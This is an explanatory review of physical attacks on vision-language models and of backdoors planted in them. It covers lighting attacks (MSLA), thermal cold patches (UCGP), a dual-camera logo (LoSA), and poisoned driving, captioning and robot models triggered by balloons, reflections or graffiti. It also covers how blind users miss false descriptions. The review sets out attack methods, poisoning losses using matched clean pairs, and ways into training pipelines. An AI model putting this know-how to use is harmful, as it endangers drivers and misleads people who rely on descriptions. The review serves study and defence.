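Unlike misleading signs, coloured light and changes in heat contain no words for bystanders to read, and they can look like a reflection or be invisible. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) shine a coloured triangle onto a scene to make VLMs misdescribe it. They present this method, Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks (MSLA), as the first physical attack on VLMs, although PhysPatch and CHAI both came out in 2025.

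### A triangle described by nine numbers

The triangle's corners lie on a circle. Two numbers place the circle's centre $(x, y)$, one gives its radius $r$, three set the amounts of red, green and blue, and three are the angles $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3$ at which the corners sit:

$$x_i = x + r\sin\phi_i, \qquad y_i = y + r\cos\phi_i .$$

Any three different angles give a valid triangle, so the search never produces impossible shapes. Zhao and colleagues limit the radius to a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture.

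The attack targets a CLIP encoder, which gives each of 80 object names a probability $p_k$ for the picture. The search looks for the triangle with the lowest value of the fitness function

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(p_{\text{true}} + \epsilon) - H, \qquad H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k .$$

The logarithm falls as the right name becomes less probable, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps it finite. $H$ is the entropy, which grows as the probability spreads over more names. Suppose the picture shows a bowl and there are only three names. Four candidate triangles might score as follows (the numbers are made up):

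| Triangle | "bowl" (true) | "cup" | "sink" | $\log p_{\text{true}}$ | $H$ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 1.04 | −1.73 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.69 | 0.78 | −1.47 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.39 | −0.50 |

A genetic algorithm generates better triangles from such a list. It selects parents through small tournaments between randomly drawn candidates. If A meets D and B meets C, A and B win and become parents. In crossover, a child might inherit its position and radius from A and its colour and angles from B. Mutation then changes some of the child's numbers slightly, for instance by moving one corner from 130 to 141 degrees. The algorithm scores the new triangles and starts the next round. Zhao and colleagues used 50 triangles per round and at most 200 rounds, stopping as soon as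 "bowl" was no longer the most probable name.

A side effect of the entropy term is that triangle A scores better than B, even though B is within two percentage points of making the model label the bowl a cup. The fitness function rewards general uncertainty over any particular mistake, and the attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives.

In the paper's comparison of fitness functions, replacing the plain probability with its logarithm lowered the four encoders' accuracy by a further 3 to 14 points. But a tournament depends only on how candidates rank, and taking a logarithm doesn't change their ranking, so the improvement must have come from chance or from some other difference between the runs. Adding the entropy term lowered accuracy by another 2 to 5 points, a difference small enough to be chance with 300 pictures.

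### Captions of digitally lit pictures

MSLA reuses the pictures and scoring method of an earlier attack, ITA (Illumination Transformation Attack), which *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) tested only in simulation. ITA uses 12 numbers to set the position, brightness and spread of three virtual lamps. The image generator IC-Light redraws the whole picture under this lighting, and an evolutionary search adjusts the lamps to lower the probability CLIP assigns to the correct label. *Light as Deception* (2025) also relights pictures with IC-Light and uses a GPT model to guide the search.

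Both MSLA and ITA used 300 MSCOCO photographs. The researchers altered the photographs to attack CLIP encoders, then tested them without further optimisation on six generative models built on the same kinds of encoder. GPT-4 scored the models' captions for consistency and their answers to questions for correctness, both out of 100.

| Model | Captions: clean | ITA | MSLA | VQA: clean | ITA | MSLA |
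|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78.6 | 63.7 | 56.2 | 68 | 48 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 72.1 | 61.6 | 56.3 | 64 | 43 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo 3B | 70.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 45 | 19 | 3 |
| BLIP-2 3.4B | 75.1 | 60.9 | 53.9 | 63 | 38 | 6 |
| BLIP-2 4.1B | 75.0 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 54 | 33 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP 4.1B | 76.5 | 63.2 | 59.4 | 68 | 44 | 15 |

MSLA lowered the caption scores by about 16 to 28 points and VQA correctness by 38 to 57 points. All six are small open models from 2023 and early 2024, and neither paper tested a commercial model.

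When Liu and colleagues placed ITA's lamps at random, caption scores still fell by about 6 points on average, compared with about 14 for the optimised lamps. Nearly half of ITA's effect on captions came from the relighting itself. MSLA has no equivalent control using a randomly chosen triangle of the same size, which would show how much the search contributes. GPT-4o rated ITA's redrawn pictures about 2.1 out of 4 for naturalness, against 3.65 for the originals.

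The lowest VQA scores are hard to explain. MSLA's examples include yes-or-no questions, and a model that ignored the picture and guessed would get about half of those right. Unless such questions were rare, scores of 3% or 6% are worse than guessing. The paper gives no breakdown by question type that could settle this.

The clean and ITA scores in the MSLA paper also match those in the ITA paper to the second decimal place. Zhao and colleagues apparently copied these scores and had GPT-4 score only their own altered pictures. If GPT-4's version or settings had changed in the meantime, part of the reported drop would be due to that change.

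### A flashlight and a phone on a tripod

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues first filmed each scene without the coloured light and optimised the triangle on those frames, so each triangle was made for one object from one camera position. They then put a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a flashlight and recorded five- to seven-second videos with a phone on a tripod.

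The digital attack lays a half-transparent colour over the picture, so a dark triangle can darken a white wall. A flashlight can't reproduce this because it only adds light. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this mismatch by measuring how the plastic sheet looked through the camera and starting the search from that colour. Liu and colleagues point out that bright surroundings overwhelm projected light, but the MSLA paper doesn't state how bright the rooms were or how far away the flashlight was.

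Under a real light, EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP misclassified a larger share of video frames than OpenAI's CLIP did. In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool, with its accuracy falling from 93% to 11%, and EVA-CLIP had been the hardest, falling from 98% to 36%. The digital ranking therefore did not predict which encoder would fail under a real light, though the physical ranking is based on a handful of objects.

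There are no physical success rates for captions. Zhao and colleagues picked out frames in which the caption was wrong. In one, a model that had correctly described a bowl on a shelf produced the caption "a coffee table with a built-in sink". In the VQA examples, models identified a backpack as a vase and a computer mouse as a remote control. These frames show that a real triangle of light can produce a false description, but not how often it does, or how often the same models misdescribed the scenes without the light.

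### Cold patches for thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off. A printed pattern has nearly the same temperature all over, so it mostly disappears in the image. An attacker therefore has to make parts of a surface warmer or colder. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, which first appeared in April 2026, does this with a pattern of cold curves called the Universal Curved-Grid Patch (UCGP).

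The pattern starts as a grid of five by five cells. One number per cell switches its borders on or off, and one number per border bends it into a curve. That makes 85 numbers, compared with thousands of pixels in an ordinary patch. Thick, connected curves also suit thermal imaging, where fine detail would be lost because heat spreads through cloth and the camera has low resolution.

The search has no false label or sentence as its goal. It tries to make the image encoder's features unlike those of any normal person. The researchers collected the features of many clean pictures of people, computed their mean $\mu$, and found the main directions $U$ in which they vary, for instance with pose, size and warmth. For a patched picture with features $z'$, the search maximises

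$$r = \lVert (I - UU^{\top})(z' - \mu) \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the bracket removes every change along the normal directions. Suppose features had only three numbers, and people differed in the first two but always scored near zero on the third. A patch that changed only the first two would gain nothing, because the result would still look like a person in a different pose, whereas moving the third number to 2 would gain 4.

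Another term rewards patches that change which pictures of people lie close together in the encoder's feature space, and a further term limits the patch's area and sharp edges. During the search, random warps imitate folds in clothing, and EOT covers changes in view, brightness and sensor noise. An evolutionary algorithm picks the 85 numbers using the encoder's features but not its gradients, so the attacker's access lies between black-box and white-box.

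The digital test used 300 MSCOCO photographs of people that an image generator had converted to look like infrared. Every picture used the same patch, with sides a quarter of the person's height. The encoders mislabelled between 34.3% (Meta-CLIP) and 94.3% (OpenAI's CLIP) of the people, and the wrong labels included zebra, giraffe and frisbee. Against OpenAI's CLIP, a grid with random connections succeeded only 5.3% of the time and one with straight lines 7.0%, so covering the chest isn't enough to fool it.

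The patch lowered caption scores for infrared versions of LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP by 15.2 to 19.5 points out of 100, this time with GPT-5 as the judge. VQA correctness fell by 15.5 to 22.6 points. Older thermal patterns, designed to hide people from detectors, lowered the same models' caption scores by 4 to 14 points, so the patch's advantage over them is smaller for captions than for labels. The patch also transferred poorly between encoders. The version made for OpenAI's CLIP fooled OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP about 14% of the time and Meta-CLIP 51% of the time.

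In the physical test, the wearer had cold patches at 24 °C on an inner garment, covered by an outer garment. An onlooker saw ordinary clothes, while the thermal camera showed the curves clearly. The researchers filmed for 80 to 90 seconds indoors, at distances of 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and again outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of the sampled frames indoors and 74.0% outdoors. These distances are much longer than those at which CAPatch's printed sheet worked with a phone's normal lens.

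The percentages are for labels, and any label other than "person" counted as a success. For captions, the physical evidence again consists of examples. Each rate comes from one continuous video sampled at three frames per second, so it has the same statistical weakness as the CAPatch figures. The paper reports no rate for the same wearer without the patch, which matters because the encoders had learned infrared from generated pictures and a real thermal video might confuse them even without the patch.

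### A logo for two kinds of camera

Some surveillance systems combine a visible-light camera with a thermal one, and a cold patch under a jacket doesn't change the visible image. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (May 2026) presented a patch of nested curved triangles designed to work in both images at once. The patch has the same shape in each image but different shading, and they tested it only on image files.

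In November, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* with LoSA, a method that keeps the outline of an existing brand logo and changes its colours, size and position. Twenty numbers describe the design. Its aim is more specific than UCGP's because both encoders must choose the same category, which the attacker fixes beforehand. One example pairs an Evernote logo, an elephant's head, with the target "elephant".

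Both encoders chose the target in 29.1% to 90.0% of image pairs, depending on the dataset, and a random patch never achieved this. But Zhang and colleagues give no results for the logo in its original colours. An elephant logo may bias a model toward "elephant" without optimisation, just as PhysPatch's faint stop sign may have helped its attack.

LoSA is wearable only in principle. The search produces a new design for every pair of pictures and tests it in a single view, whereas a logo on a jacket has to work unchanged in every frame. The infrared half is a bigger problem. A small neural network predicts how each colour will look in infrared, but it learned from colour samples that an image generator had converted to infrared. Real thermal cameras respond to temperature, so red and blue ink on the same shirt would look almost alike. When the researchers filled the infrared logo with uniform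 grey, which is probably closer to what a thermal camera would record, joint success fell from 71.2% to 42.3%. They leave physical tests to future work.

### What a judge model's score can show

Two correct captions, such as "a cyclist in traffic" and "a man riding his bike down a busy road", may share hardly any words. Unlike word matching, a language model can detect that they agree. It can also score thousands of captions cheaply. When the same model scores captions of clean and altered pictures with the same instructions, a large drop in score is good evidence that the captions got worse.

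The average score doesn't show how the captions got worse. Suppose 100 captions each score 75 on clean pictures, and the average falls to 55 under attack. Every caption may have lost 20 points, perhaps by leaving out details, or 27 captions may have become completely false and dropped to zero while the other 73 stayed the same. A user would hardly notice the first change but could be harmed by the second. None of these papers reports the distribution of scores, so MSLA's loss of 16 to 28 points can't be converted into a share of false captions.

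Scores from different papers aren't comparable. MSLA and ITA used GPT-4, UCGP used GPT-5 and LoSA used GPT-6.1 Sol, and each paper used its own images. UCGP lowered the scores of the captioners it tested by 15 to 20 points, but this doesn't show that it is weaker than MSLA.

Judge models can be biased. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) summarises research in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, as well as research in which judges were influenced by the order and length of answers and favoured their own answers. According to *Relative Bias* (2025), scores aren't always reproducible and can change with rewording or formatting. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) concerns judges that favour certain models. If that preference is constant, it largely cancels out when one model's clean and attacked captions are compared, but it can distort a ranking of models.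 A bias against short captions wouldn't cancel out if the attack made captions shorter.

Researchers can check a judge before relying on it. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested its judges of speech descriptions by planting errors in good captions to see whether the scores fell, and by having 13 listeners choose the better caption in 100 pairs. Most listeners' choice matched the judges' on 85.9% of all pairs, 93.3% of pairs with scores far apart, and 73.3% of pairs that were nearly tied. If caption judging for attacked pictures is similar, drops of 20 points are probably real and differences of 2 or 3 points between attacks mean little. The UCGP paper lists a larger human check as future work. For LoSA, people rated how natural the logos looked, but only GPT-6.1 Sol judged the captions.

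### A worse caption and a chosen one

A caption can score low because it is vague, because it is false in some random way, or because it contains the falsehood the attacker chose. The coffee table with a sink is specific and false, but nobody planned it. An attacker who wants to send a guard to the wrong door or blame an incident on a particular object needs to control the caption's content.

Zhang and colleagues measured this separately for LoSA, using GPT-6.1 Sol to check whether captions mentioned the target as part of the scene rather than as a printed picture. Averaged over six models, 29.9% of visible and 41.1% of infrared captions did. But for one version of BLIP-2, the caption consistency score for visible pictures fell by 5.0 points with LoSA and by almost as much, 4.6 points, with a random patch, which never made both encoders choose the target. An attack that looks almost harmless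 on a consistency score can therefore still differ from a random patch in what it makes a model report.

In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to get the word "giraffe" into captions and checked for it directly, without using a judge for this purpose. They accepted plurals and synonyms, and excluded pictures whose clean caption already mentioned a giraffe. With an optimised grey patch covering about 5% of the picture, "giraffe" appeared in 86.0% to 96.3% of captions from three models of the BLIP family. Unoptimised grey patches of the same size never produced it in the BLIP-2 test. The attack was digital and white-box, with a new patch for every picture. As with CaptionFool, a caption still counts as a success if it also mentions the picture's real content.

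An intruder on a thermal camera only needs the caption to leave out the person, whatever else it describes. CAPatch's keyword-hiding rate measures this. All 300 pictures in the UCGP test show people, so the same rate would have been easy to calculate, but the paper reports only the average loss of consistency.

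## Ordinary objects as triggers planted during training

A balloon carries no optimised pattern or text, so a VLM without a backdoor will normally just describe it. It triggers a false answer only if an attacker has already planted a backdoor in the model, which requires access to the model or its training data before deployment. After that, anyone can trigger the false answer with a shop-bought balloon, and bystanders will see nothing odd. An attack with a patch or sign requires access only to the scene, but the trigger may take thousands of queries to compute and may fail a few metres away.

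### A balloon edited into street scenes

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, built BadVLMDriver, which they describe as the first backdoor against driving VLMs that works with everyday objects. They assume an attacker who supplies the VLM to a car company and controls its training completely. The attacker wants the model to give sensible driving advice until an object such as a balloon appears, and then to recommend accelerating or braking suddenly.

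The researchers added the objects to existing pictures because photographing thousands of streets with a balloon in them would be expensive. They gave 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, to InstructPix2Pix, an image generator that edits pictures from written instructions.

Producing the false answers took two steps. First, the unmodified VLM generated a safe recommendation from the edited picture, such as slowing down to keep a distance from a traffic cone. A separate language model then replaced only the action, so that the answer recommended braking suddenly to keep a distance from the cone. Each false answer therefore fit its picture. A language model with 7 billion parameters made these replacements about as well as GPT-3.5.

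For training, they paired each edited picture $\hat x$ and false answer $\hat y$ with the original picture $x$ and the answer $y$ that the VLM had given to it before the attack. With $q$ for the question, the training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\alpha\sum_{\text{edited}}\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x, q)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{original}}\log p_\theta(y \mid x, q).$$

The first sum rewards the false answer when the balloon is there, and the second rewards the old answer when it isn't. The two pictures in a pair differ mainly in the balloon, so the model can do well on both sums only if its answer depends on the balloon. The weight $\alpha$ worked best between 1/6 and 2/3.

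Leaving out the original pictures ruined the attack, because the model then gave the attacker's answer to 96% to 100% of clean pictures and no one would deploy it in a car. Replacing the rewritten answers with one fixed sentence was nearly as bad, causing false triggers in 35% to 83% of clean pictures, probably because the model memorized the sentence.

### Real photographs

Ni and colleagues first tested the backdoor on 1,000 other nuScenes pictures, again with the object edited in. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5. The success rate is the share of edited pictures for which the model recommended the attacker's action, and the false-trigger rate is the share of unedited pictures for which it did so.

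| Object | Brake suddenly: success / false triggers | Accelerate suddenly: success / false triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% / 3.7% | 87.6% / 1.6% |
| Balloon | 80.4% / 0.3% | 89.5% / 1.1% |
| Football | 70.5% / 1.1% | 65.2% / 0.5% |
| Rose | 67.6% / 1.9% | 70.1% / 1.8% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% / 0.9% | 57.8% / 2.1% |

MiniGPT-4 was somewhat harder to backdoor, with success rates of 57% to 79%. Some of the apparent false triggers for the cone may have been genuine, since cones are common on city streets and a few of the "clean" pictures may have contained real ones.

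These figures have a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Image generators leave traces in the pictures they edit, and every picture with a balloon, in both training and testing, was edited. The model could have learned to recognise those traces instead of the balloon. Editing an object that wasn't a trigger into the test pictures would have shown whether it did.

Real photographs contain no editing traces, so the test on them largely resolves this worry. The researchers used 100 photographs of people holding red balloons, 25 of traffic cones and 25 of footballs. They took some themselves and found others online. With the balloon, the backdoored LLaVA recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of the photographs, though with a sample of 100 the true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%. The other rates range from 65% to 92%, although 25 photographs can't produce a rate of 65% (16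 of 25 is 64%). The model failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one with many parked bicycles.

The false-trigger rates, however, come only from nuScenes. The paper reports no comparable photographs without a balloon, so the model may have reacted partly to pictures that looked unlike its training data. It also doesn't test similar objects, such as a red ball or a blue balloon. The often-quoted pairing of 92% success with 0.3% false triggers is doubtful because, in the main results, 0.3% is the rate for the balloon that causes braking, while the one that causes acceleration has a rate of 1.1%.

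### Captions with a planted falsehood

The first backdoors for captioners were cruder. *Object-oriented backdoor attack against image captioning* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) added faint digital noise to the objects in 30% of the training pictures and captioned all of these pictures "you are under attack". Show-Attend-and-Tell then wrote that caption, or something close to it, for 95% to 98% of noisy test pictures and 2% to 5% of clean ones. Anyone who skimmed the training captions would notice that almost a third were identical.

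Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, changed a single noun in the caption instead. Their captioner describes a dog with the trigger on it as a cat and gets the rest of the scene right. The trigger is a faint 16 × 16 pixel square in a 256 × 256 picture. Before poisoning the data, they optimised the trigger to make an object detector mistake dogs for cats, so training the captioner only had to strengthen an association already present in the pattern. Like Ni and colleagues, they also included the clean version of every poisoned picture, which raised the success rate considerably.

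Poisoning 2% to 5% of the training data put the wrong noun in 81% to 90% of captions across four captioners. The square worked 85.7% of the time when it was in the middle of the dog, but only 46% to 51% of the time when it was in a corner of the box around the dog. The experiments used squares pasted into image files, not printed ones. The square's colours differ from the background by at most 20 levels out of 255, and printing and photographing it would probably destroy much of that difference.

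A trigger can also be something already in the photograph. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier scores how strongly each training photograph shows a chosen concept, such as a dog, and the attacker changes only the captions of photographs that score above a threshold. In a variant, the attacker suppresses the internal features associated with cats during training, and the finished model calls cats dogs even though its backdoor training contained no cats. Neither attack edits the photographs, so a filter has no altered pixels to remove. But a backdoor tied to a common concept is hard to hide, because anyone who tests the model with a photograph of a dog will trigger it.

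### Reflections, graffiti and camera noise

Reflections are common on windscreens, so they make inconspicuous triggers. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) digitally overlaid faint images of people, vehicles and birds on front-camera pictures. They trained two VLMs to begin their answers to such pictures with a long story or a fake update notice. The harm comes from the delay, since the answer that follows is still meant to be correct.

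With 10% of the data poisoned, the long opening appeared in 0% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, the reflected object and the text. For one model, the rate was under 3% with 5% of the data poisoned and 61% to 71% with 20%. The published rates for the two texts are identical to two decimal places at three of the four poisoning levels, which looks like a copying error. A reflection of one object often set off a backdoor trained with another, so ordinary reflections might well set one off by accident. The paper reports no false-trigger rate that would show whether they do, and its tests used no photographs of real reflections.

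Graffiti was a weak trigger on its own. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a question translated from English, for instance into Chinese. The graffiti was added to walls in driving pictures with an image generator, so this trigger, too, existed only in image files. With 10% of the data poisoned, the combination worked every time on both models tested, and so did the translated question alone. Graffiti alone worked in 65% of cases on the smaller model and 20% on the larger one. These are the relevant figures for a physical attack, because someone painting graffiti doesn't choose the language of the car's questions. All the rates are multiples of 5%, so each may rest on only 20 examples.

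*Phantasia* (2026) uses random noise of the kind cameras produce in poor light, again added digitally. Such a trigger needs no object, but the attacker cannot control when it activates.

### Objects in front of robots

Most tests with physical objects come from robotics. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) present an attack called TrojanRobot. They used a phone to photograph a workspace without and then with a common object, and trained a module on the paired images. The module sits between a robot's planner and its VLM. When the object is in view, the module changes the list of things the VLM should look for, and the arm picks up the wrong one. The researchers tested the attack on physical robot arms. Their stronger version needs no poisoned training because it uses an ordinary VLM with a hidden system prompt that specifies what to do when the object is in view.

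*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports up to ten activations in ten trials on real arms after attackers altered only five training demonstrations. Common workshop objects triggered the arm to drop what it was carrying. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the state of an object as the trigger, in simulation and on a real arm. These results show that a camera can reliably pick up a planted trigger, but they are weak evidence about captioning because the systems output movements rather than text. *State Backdoor* (2026), however, argues that visible triggers work poorly in changing surroundings, and uses the arm's starting position instead.

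In *BEAT* (2025), Zhan, Ha and colleagues backdoored VLMs that plan the actions of household robots in simulated homes. When the robot sees a knife, it abandons its task and puts the knife on the sofa. After ordinary training on a mixture of examples, one model started the attack in 81% of the scenes with no trigger. The researchers then added pairs of moments that were identical except for the trigger object, and trained the model to prefer the attacker's action when the object was present and the normal action when it was absent. After this training, the model never started the attack in 100 scenes without the object, and the attack succeeded in 81% of the scenes with it. Together with the results for driving and captioning, this suggests that matched pairs are the most important part of making a backdoor usable.

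### Getting into the training

The attacker's easiest route is probably to release a free model. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a fine-tuned VLM on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that developers download it because it does well on standard tasks. According to *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), training a poisoned LLaVA takes only about 20 minutes with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Persuading a car maker to install the poisoned model is much harder, so the threat is more realistic for small developers who build on whatever they can download.

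Attackers can also plant backdoors in closed models that allow fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues did this to GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although it didn't support their training on pairs. The attack succeeded in 32% and 56% of scenes in the two test environments, with false triggers in 10% and 20%. An attacker would still have to get others to use the fine-tuned version, for example by building it into a product.

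Poisoning outside data requires less access but gives less control, because someone else runs the training. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes such an attack, which leaves the loss and the image encoder unchanged. In the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a poisoning rate of 1% means about 200 examples among 20,000, which one contributor could supply. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) found poisoning of open robot data practical at extremely low cost, though the trigger was a word in the instruction, not an object. Low rates were too weak for some combinations of attack, model and dataset in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which had to raise them to get a strong attack to test against.

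### What testing can reveal

Standard benchmark scores give almost no sign of a backdoor. On VQAv2, which asks general questions about images, LLaVA scored 79.8% without a backdoor, and the ten versions with BadVLMDriver backdoors scored 79.6% to 79.7%. In the graffiti study, most scores on clean driving questions rose.

A buyer who reads individual answers is more likely to find the backdoor. Like a false traffic sign, it needs to work only once to be noticed, so if it responds to a share $r$ of ordinary test pictures, the chance of seeing it in $n$ pictures is again $1-(1-r)^n$. Suppose the trigger object appears in one picture in 10,000 and works 90% of the time. The chance of seeing the backdoor in 1,000 pictures is then 9%. If the backdoor also responds to 0.3% of pictures without the object, the chance rises to 95%, so these false triggers are more likely to expose it than the object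 itself. The tester still has to ask what the car should do, and to recognise one strange answer in a thousand as more than an ordinary mistake.

Testers could also use Ni and colleagues' tools to edit hundreds of different objects into their pictures and look for sudden changes in the answers. This might identify a balloon as a trigger, but it would be far less likely to find two objects that work only together, a possibility that Zhan and colleagues raise for future attacks.

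Automatic detectors did badly against the single-noun captioning attack. STRIP blends a suspicious picture with many others. A backdoored classifier tends to keep giving the attacker's label for these blends, so its answers vary unusually little. Fan and colleagues found no such drop in variation with the captions, since most of each caption still depended on the rest of the picture. Maps of the regions that influenced the caption didn't help either, because they highlighted the dog, as they would in a clean picture.

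A buyer can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Ni and colleagues trained their football model further on clean pictures from the rear camera, and 3,000 of them brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They consider this too much work for companies that rely on outside models, but they edited at least as many pictures for the attack, and a car company should have plenty. They didn't test whether further training would also remove a backdoor designed to survive it.

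## What false descriptions mean for people who rely on them

Someone testing a model for a backdoor can look at the picture and see that the answer is wrong. A blind person who asks an app what is on the table usually can't check the answer this way, and a guard who reads a written log instead of watching the video doesn't check it. In both cases, a false description does harm mainly when the person believes it and acts on it. Studies of how blind people deal with ordinary mistakes by description software suggest which false descriptions they would fail to notice. These studies don't show how often anyone attacks such software, because the models made the mistakes without being attacked.

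### Apps, glasses and human helpers

Microsoft's Seeing AI describes aloud what a user photographs with a phone and answers follow-up questions. Be My AI does much the same with an OpenAI model. It is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects users to sighted volunteers by live video. Aira offers a similar video service with trained agents. Many people combine these services. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people for *Misfitting With AI*. All of them used Seeing AI, 22 also used Be My Eyes volunteers and 16 used Aira. Smart glasses such as Meta's Ray-Ban models move the camera to the wearer's face and leave both hands free.

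According to *AIDEN* (2025), which describes a prototype assistant, existing commercial apps don't warn users in real time when the model's confidence is low. In interviews for *Sighted by Default* (2025), blind and low-vision people asked for uncertainty to be stated openly, and one warned against AI that fills in what it can't see without telling the user.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of everyday use. The researchers built an app modelled on Seeing AI, using GPT-4o, and 20 experienced users kept a diary with it for two weeks in late 2024. When the researchers checked the app's output against the photographs, about 92% of the 551 first descriptions contained nothing false, but the app had answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and refused to answer another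 10.8%. When the question was about text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained something false, often a detail such as an address, a cooking time or a dose given as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

Users rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries (6%). That is far below the 22.2% of answers that were incorrect, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because an entry could contain several questions or none. Low ratings typically came from people who had found the mistake by acting on the answer or by asking a sighted person. One user learned while boarding a plane that the app had misread a seat number.

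The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis of six of the diaries, found that people still trusted the app in high-stakes situations, including for advice on medical doses. Current models probably misread fewer labels than the 2024 version of GPT-4o, but this may not make an attack easier to notice, because users get less practice in doubting a model that is nearly always right. In an earlier diary study by the same group, only 32% of an older captioner's descriptions were fully accurate, and users were often sceptical of them.

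### Explaining a mismatch away

People believed wrong captions before VLMs existed. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatically captioned pictures. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. They told the participants beforehand that a computer had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that phrases such as "I'm not really sure" indicated low confidence.

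In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people thought the country's best days were over and urged readers to prove them wrong. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described, with low confidence, a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said that she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, yet she would probably have shared this one. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant guessed that the tennis player might be gay.

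Six people are a small sample. A tweet also gives little idea of what its picture shows, so almost any caption can be made to fit. Filling in gaps is often sensible, too. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) reports that trust and satisfaction didn't consistently follow accuracy, because users could sometimes infer what they needed from a poor or partly correct description. But the same habit can lead users to make a believable story out of a caption caused by an attacker.

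### Half the errors in a bag of groceries

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many mistakes people catch when they can hold the object. The researchers sent 12 blind and low-vision people 15 grocery products and a phone with an app that named each product from a photograph. The app used a version of Inception v3 retrained on these products. Kurakin and colleagues had fooled the original Inception v3 classifier with printed pictures. Participants went through all 15 products twice, each time saying whether the app had named the product correctly and how certain they were.

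| What happened | Average number per person | Participant certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, accepted | 21.8 | 90% |
| Wrong label, accepted | 3.7 | 84% |
| Wrong label, rejected | 3.2 | 76% |
| Right label, rejected | 0.8 | 40% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors. The app was right 76% of the time, and 86% of the labels they accepted were right, so checking helped, but less than one might hope given that they were holding the product. They were nearly as sure of the wrong labels they accepted as of the right ones, so their certainty was almost useless as a guide. They also didn't improve with practice, catching 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

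Eight of the 12 nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify. People who miss an error have no way of knowing there was one, which also affects what people report about their daily use. In nine of the 20 participant-app pairs that Hong and Kacorri asked about, the participant never checked the app's output. One participant said that if Seeing AI called a banknote a five-dollar bill, he believed it.

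### What touch, context and a second photograph can reveal

People can catch a false label by touch or sound when the object it names would feel or sound different from the one in their hand. Hong and Kacorri's participants could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth moved like a liquid. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees shakes cans to tell beans from corn, and another rejected the label "ice pop" after feeling the cellophane around a pack of corn on the cob. But cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke feel the same, as do two flavours of sparkling water. Touch also can't reveal a printed dose, a stain on a shirt or anything across the room. Some interviewees avoided asking AI about stains or dropped items because they couldn't check the answer.

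Context helps users spot implausible descriptions, but it can't confirm that a plausible one is true. Users of text recognition know that a web address ending in "dot corn" should end in "dot com". One man doubted Be My AI when it listed brands that he knew his usual bar didn't sell. But when Seeing AI once read the date "10/01" on a work document as October 1st, the result sounded reasonable even though the intended date was January 10th. Users can also doubt a correct description. One teacher doubted a description of a vending machine in the staff room, then learned from a colleague that it was there.

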